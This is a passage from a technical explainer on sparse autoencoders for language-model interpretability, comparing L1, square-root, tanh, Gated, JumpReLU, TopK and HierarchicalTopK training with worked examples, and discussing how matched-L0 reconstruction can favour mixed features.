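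One researcher used SAEs to study a circuit, the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. The researcher reported informally that keeping the 10 strongest features per prompt from an SAE with an L0 of 50 worked better than using an SAE with an L0 of 10, both on a task-specific measure and in their own judgement of interpretability. The comparison covered only one circuit, and the researcher published no numbers. A narrow task may also need only a few strong features, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary text.

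TopK SAEs give the opposite result. In the truncation tests described earlier, Balagansky and colleagues got worse reconstructions by cutting a TopK SAE from 128 features to 64 or 32 than by training one at the lower number. This is probably because TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty. Training them at a low $k$ avoids the damage that a strong penalty does, while cutting them still removes weak features that the strong ones came to depend on during training. The experiments used different language models, so this explanation is untested.

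### Why a strong penalty can do more harm than a cut

Suppose a token contains five perpendicular features with true coefficients of 3, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and only two may stay active. An L1 penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every coefficient, so $\lambda$ must be 1.6 to remove the third feature. The alternative is to train with $\lambda = 0.2$ and keep the two largest activations.

| Method | Recorded activations | Error from shrinkage | Error from missing features | Total squared error |
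|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty ($\lambda = 1.6$) | 2.2 and 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 2.26 |
| Weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.2$), then cut | 2.9 and 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Both methods select the same two features, but the strong penalty more than doubles the error because, unlike a cutoff, it also shrinks the features it keeps.

Refitting the activations would remove the shrinkage in both rows and make the methods equal. Gradient pursuit refits the activations without using the encoder's values, so shrinkage can't explain Google DeepMind's main result. The dictionaries themselves must have differed in quality. This agrees with the earlier finding that correcting shrinkage closes only a small part of the gap between standard and Gated SAEs.

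A strong penalty can worsen the dictionary by favoring features that combine concepts. As calculated earlier, two perpendicular features firing equally incur about 1.41 times the penalty of a single feature that rebuilds the same vector. If two concepts often occur together, using one combined feature for both therefore lowers the penalty. This reduction grows with $\lambda$, so a stronger penalty pushes training harder toward using up a feature on the combination.

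Sparser training also gives each feature fewer updates, because a feature learns only from tokens on which it fires. At an L0 of 20, the average feature fires on a fifth as many tokens as at an L0 of 100.

Part of the advantage could come from weak activations, which, as Google DeepMind also notes, raise L0 without contributing much to the reconstruction. Several of the 20 activations in an SAE trained to an L0 of 20 may be weak, while the top 20 activations from a less sparse SAE will mostly be large. It would be fairer to cut both SAEs, for example one from an L0 of 100 to 20 and the other from 30 to 20.

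The penalty can't be arbitrarily weak, though. With no penalty, nothing in training keeps the code sparse, and the top 20 activations could contribute only a small part of a reconstruction spread over thousands of features. The best training L0 for a given cutoff lies somewhere in between and has to be found by experiment.

### Penalties that spare strong activations

Instead of cutting afterwards, one can change the penalty so that it removes weak activations and leaves strong ones mostly alone. *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* tries this by replacing the sum of activations with the sum of their square roots:

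$$\lambda \sum_i \sqrt{f_i}$$

A penalty's slope determines how hard the penalty pushes an activation $f$ down. The slope here is $\lambda/(2\sqrt{f})$, which is $5\lambda$ at an activation of 0.01, $\lambda$ at 0.25 and $\lambda/4$ at 4.

Anthropic tried a penalty that levels off completely:

$$\frac{A}{B}\sum_i \tanh(B f_i)$$

The penalty has a slope of $A$ near zero, like an L1 penalty with that coefficient, and a slope of almost zero for strong activations. $B$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

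The table shows the activation that minimises the squared error plus the penalty for a single feature, with $\lambda = A = 0.4$ and $B = 1$. The penalty in the last row is 0.4 for each active feature, whatever its strength.

| Penalty | True coefficient 3 | True coefficient 1 | True coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Square root | 2.94 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Tanh | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
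| Number of active features | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In this example, the square-root penalty sets every true coefficient below about 0.51 to zero, and the smallest nonzero activation is about 0.34. A ReLU encoder can't reproduce this jump from zero to 0.34 because its output rises continuously from zero, so the effect should be weaker in a trained SAE.

On Pythia-70M, replacing the L1 penalty with a square-root penalty raised the median activation on a few example tokens from 0.28 to 0.43. A cutoff of 0.28 would therefore remove half of the L1 SAE's activations on those tokens but fewer than half of the square-root SAE's. The square-root penalty also gave a lower patched loss at most values of L0, and its reconstructions were much closer to the right length. However, it did worse than L1 at an L0 of around 15. Taking the square root twice was worse than taking it once.

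The post suggests $\sqrt{0.1f}$ to penalize activations above 0.1 less, but this is about $0.316\sqrt{f}$, which has a lower coefficient and the same shape. A different exponent would change the shape.

The square-root SAEs also had more features that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. The sample was only 100,000 tokens, so these features probably never fired in it. The new penalty pushes hardest on activations close to zero, which may make it hard for a feature to recover once it has become weak.

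Anthropic's tanh penalty improved loss recovered at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but it produced the frequent, hard-to-interpret features described earlier. Changing $A$, $B$ and parts of the architecture didn't fix this. One theory was that an L1 penalty controls frequent features by penalising their strong activations. The simplest form of this theory predicts that a large enough tanh penalty would also eliminate them, but it did not. Anthropic put the tanh penalty aside in 2024, then used one again in its 2025 method for training JumpReLU SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong*, discussed below, follows that method.

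### Separating the cutoff from the value

Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to set its value:

$$f(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The first factor is 1 for active features and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies the two factors feature by feature. The two weight matrices share their directions and differ only in scale. An L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the gate's readings. An extra loss term penalizes the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the input from those readings.

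Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that, across models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically need half as many active features as standard SAEs for a similar reconstruction. The standard SAEs had 50% more features, to make up for the extra computation that Gated training needs. Human raters found the features of both types about equally interpretable.

Performance fell when the researchers let the extra loss term train the real decoder instead of a frozen copy. Not training the decoder on a task shaped by the L1 penalty therefore helps, as one would expect if the penalty distorts the dictionary. The researchers also suggest that pruning weak activations from standard SAEs after training might close some of the gap to Gated SAEs.

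JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active features directly:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x) > 0\big]$$

Each feature has its own threshold. On a single token, moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Across many tokens, though, some activations will be close to the threshold, and moving it switches a few of them on or off. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the effect of this switching from activations in a narrow window around the threshold.

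Training raises a feature's threshold if activations right at the threshold reduce the squared error by less than $\lambda$ on average, and lowers it if they reduce the error by more. The threshold settles where the average reduction equals $\lambda$. A global threshold chosen after training can't make this adjustment for each feature.

In JumpReLU training, the penalty sends no gradient to the encoder or decoder weights, which learn only to reconstruct. The method is therefore similar to training without a penalty and cutting afterwards, except that the dictionary can adapt to the cut as it learns.

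On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 features had a lower patched loss than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. Human and automated ratings found all three similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, but these always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. Their contribution is still not negligible, because with 79 such features (about 0.06% of 131,000), about 8 or more would be active on an average token.

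Rajamanoharan and colleagues expect that a modified loss could reduce the number of very frequent features, but say it might also move JumpReLU's curve back towards that of Gated SAEs. If so, part of JumpReLU's improvement over Gated SAEs comes from frequent features, which tend to be less interpretable.

### Training for more than one cutoff

TopK is the simplest built-in cutoff. The encoder computes

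$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

and training minimises only the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues report a better reconstruction than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, with an advantage that grows with dictionary size. The drawback is that a TopK SAE works well only near the $k$ it was trained for.

Multi-TopK reduces this problem by adding a second reconstruction loss. If $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the squared error with $k$ features, Gao and colleagues train on

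$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With $k = 32$, for example, the second term requires the top 128 features to reconstruct well too. Reconstruction then keeps improving as more features are restored, though the second term makes it slightly worse at $k$ itself. A fixed threshold also works almost exactly as well as a fixed number of features at every L0, which isn't true of ordinary TopK SAEs.

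HierarchicalTopK goes further and trains for every cutoff up to a maximum $K$. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest features, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2$$

On Gemma-2 2B, Balagansky and colleagues found that one such SAE with $K = 128$ matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 features. Computing the loss only at $j = 1$ and every eighth value of $j$ worked just as well. With every 64th value, reconstruction below 128 features was significantly worse, so the cutoffs used in training need to be fairly closely spaced.

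On an automated interpretability test, HierarchicalTopK scored almost the same at 128 active features as at 32, while ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower at 128. If this holds for other models, training for many cutoffs leaves little reason to choose a single L0 in advance.

### Does a better curve mean a better dictionary?

All of these gains are mainly in reconstruction at a given L0. Gao and colleagues point out that this measure fails in the extreme case. An SAE with infinitely many features could have one at every point in activation space and reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active feature, but its dictionary would contain no information about the structure of the activations.

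*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that the measure can also mislead in ordinary training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate artificial vectors from known features, so they can check whether an SAE has learned the right directions. In their smallest test, five perpendicular features each fire on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. One feature tends to fire with each of the other four.

A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learns all five features correctly. One of these features tends to fire alongside the other four, and an SAE trained at an L0 of 1.8 mixes some of it into them, even though it started from the correct solution. If that feature instead tends to be absent when the others fire, the SAE mixes in a negative amount of it. In a language model, a feature for French poetry could acquire a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature this way.

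Mixing two concepts in one feature can reduce the reconstruction error. Suppose concept A is present with a strength of 1, concept B joins it half the time with the same strength, and the SAE can use only one feature. If that feature points exactly along A, the squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when both are present, an average of 0.5. If the feature tilts 32 degrees towards B, the errors are about 0.28 and 0.11, so the average falls by more than half, to 0.19, even though the feature no longer matches A.

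In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the two kinds of dictionary at an L0 of 5:

| SAE at an L0 of 5 | MSE |
|---|---|
| Trained at that L0, with mixed features | 2.73 |
| Correct features, limited to that L0 | 4.88 |

The second row shows what a perfect dictionary would give if one cut it after training. It reconstructs much less accurately than the trained SAEs because its features are correct. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance, although their features were not much like the true ones.

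Truncated TopK SAEs reconstruct worse than those trained at the lower L0, but this doesn't show that their dictionaries are worse, because an SAE with correct features would also reconstruct worse when truncated. When a cut-down L1 SAE reconstructs better than one trained with a strong penalty, that is stronger evidence for the weak penalty, because comparing SAEs at matched L0 favours mixing features.

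HierarchicalTopK needs more caution for the same reason. Its loss includes the reconstructions from one feature, two features and so on, where mixing concepts in one feature helps most. Its large advantage over a truncated TopK SAE when only one or two features are kept could partly come from features that combine correlated concepts. Its good interpretability scores are some evidence against this, but they come from an automated test on one language model.

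### Can L0 be too high?

A weak penalty can also make an SAE mix features. In the 50-feature test, an SAE trained at too high an L0 (18) did this, although many of its features were still correct. Too low an L0 (5) did more damage, affecting every feature.

For language models, where the true features are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. They take the dot product of each decoder vector with many activation vectors, after subtracting the decoder bias. If each feature stands for one concept, most of these products should be near zero, because most concepts are absent from any given token. Features that mix many concepts overlap with more inputs. They sort the products from largest to smallest and record one ranked well past the number of features that could reasonably be active. In the 50-feature test, this value was lowest at the true L0.

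*Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026 poster) then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the value rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at an L0 of about 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that test how well a few features can classify text. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

An L0 of 200 is a rough guide. For one layer of Gemma, the check gave nearly the same value over a wide range of L0 above 200, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. The best L0 may also differ between features. At an L0 of 750, some features in another layer seemed to become cleaner while others mixed more concepts. JumpReLU SAEs lost much less accuracy than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, possibly because each JumpReLU feature has its own threshold.

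The strength of the penalty also matters less with JumpReLU. On the artificial data, a wide range of penalty coefficients led to an L0 close to the true value, so weakening the penalty in order to cut afterwards may hardly change L0.

Gao and colleagues found related tradeoffs in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small. They tested whether any single feature could predict the answer in 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. Performance improved as $k$ increased, then got worse. Deleting a feature also affected fewer output tokens in SAEs with a larger $k$, until $k$ reached 512, close to the 768 entries of the activation vector. But simple token patterns explained the features less well as $k$ increased. A moderately high L0 may therefore give more useful features whose individual activations are harder to explain. Displaying only the activations above a cutoff could make the features easier to explain.

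### What synthetic benchmarks add

*SynthSAEBench* tests the gap between reconstructing the data and finding the correct features on a larger scale. Its data has 16,384 known features in vectors of 768 numbers, and an average of 34 features are active at once. Some features tend to fire together, and many can fire only when a more general feature is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs in the main comparison have 4,096 features and an L0 between 15 and 45.

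Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, despite explaining relatively little variance. They train nested parts of the dictionary at once, so the first few hundred features, for example, must give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest. HierarchicalTopK also trains partial reconstructions, but it chooses the strongest features separately on each token, so no fixed group of features has to give a reasonable reconstruction by itself.

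Matching Pursuit SAEs had the opposite problem. They reconstructed the vectors well by exploiting the small overlaps between directions, but they did not learn the true features. These SAEs choose features one at a time by their overlap with the remaining error, much as Google DeepMind's search does, but they also do this during training. Google DeepMind's experiment is less exposed to the problem because its dictionaries were trained with ordinary encoders, and because its check with a plain top-$k$ cut supported the same conclusion.

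The benchmark also shows a tradeoff between precision and recall that depends on L0. Precision is the share of a feature's firings on which its matching concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's appearances on which the feature fires. Cutting a trained SAE can only remove firings, so recall cannot rise. Precision rises if the removed firings are mostly false. It would make sense to use a lower cutoff when missing a concept is a serious error, as in a search for rare signs of deception, than when the goal is a display that is easy to read.

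Cutting after training doesn't change the decoder directions, so it can't separate concepts that training has mixed. The training L0 should therefore be chosen to give the best dictionary, and the cutoff to suit the intended use. One could test this on *SynthSAEBench* by training SAEs at several values of L0, cutting them all to the same L0, and comparing their precision and recall on the known features. The best training L0 isn't necessarily 34, because an SAE with 4,096 features can't give each of the 16,384 true features its own direction.
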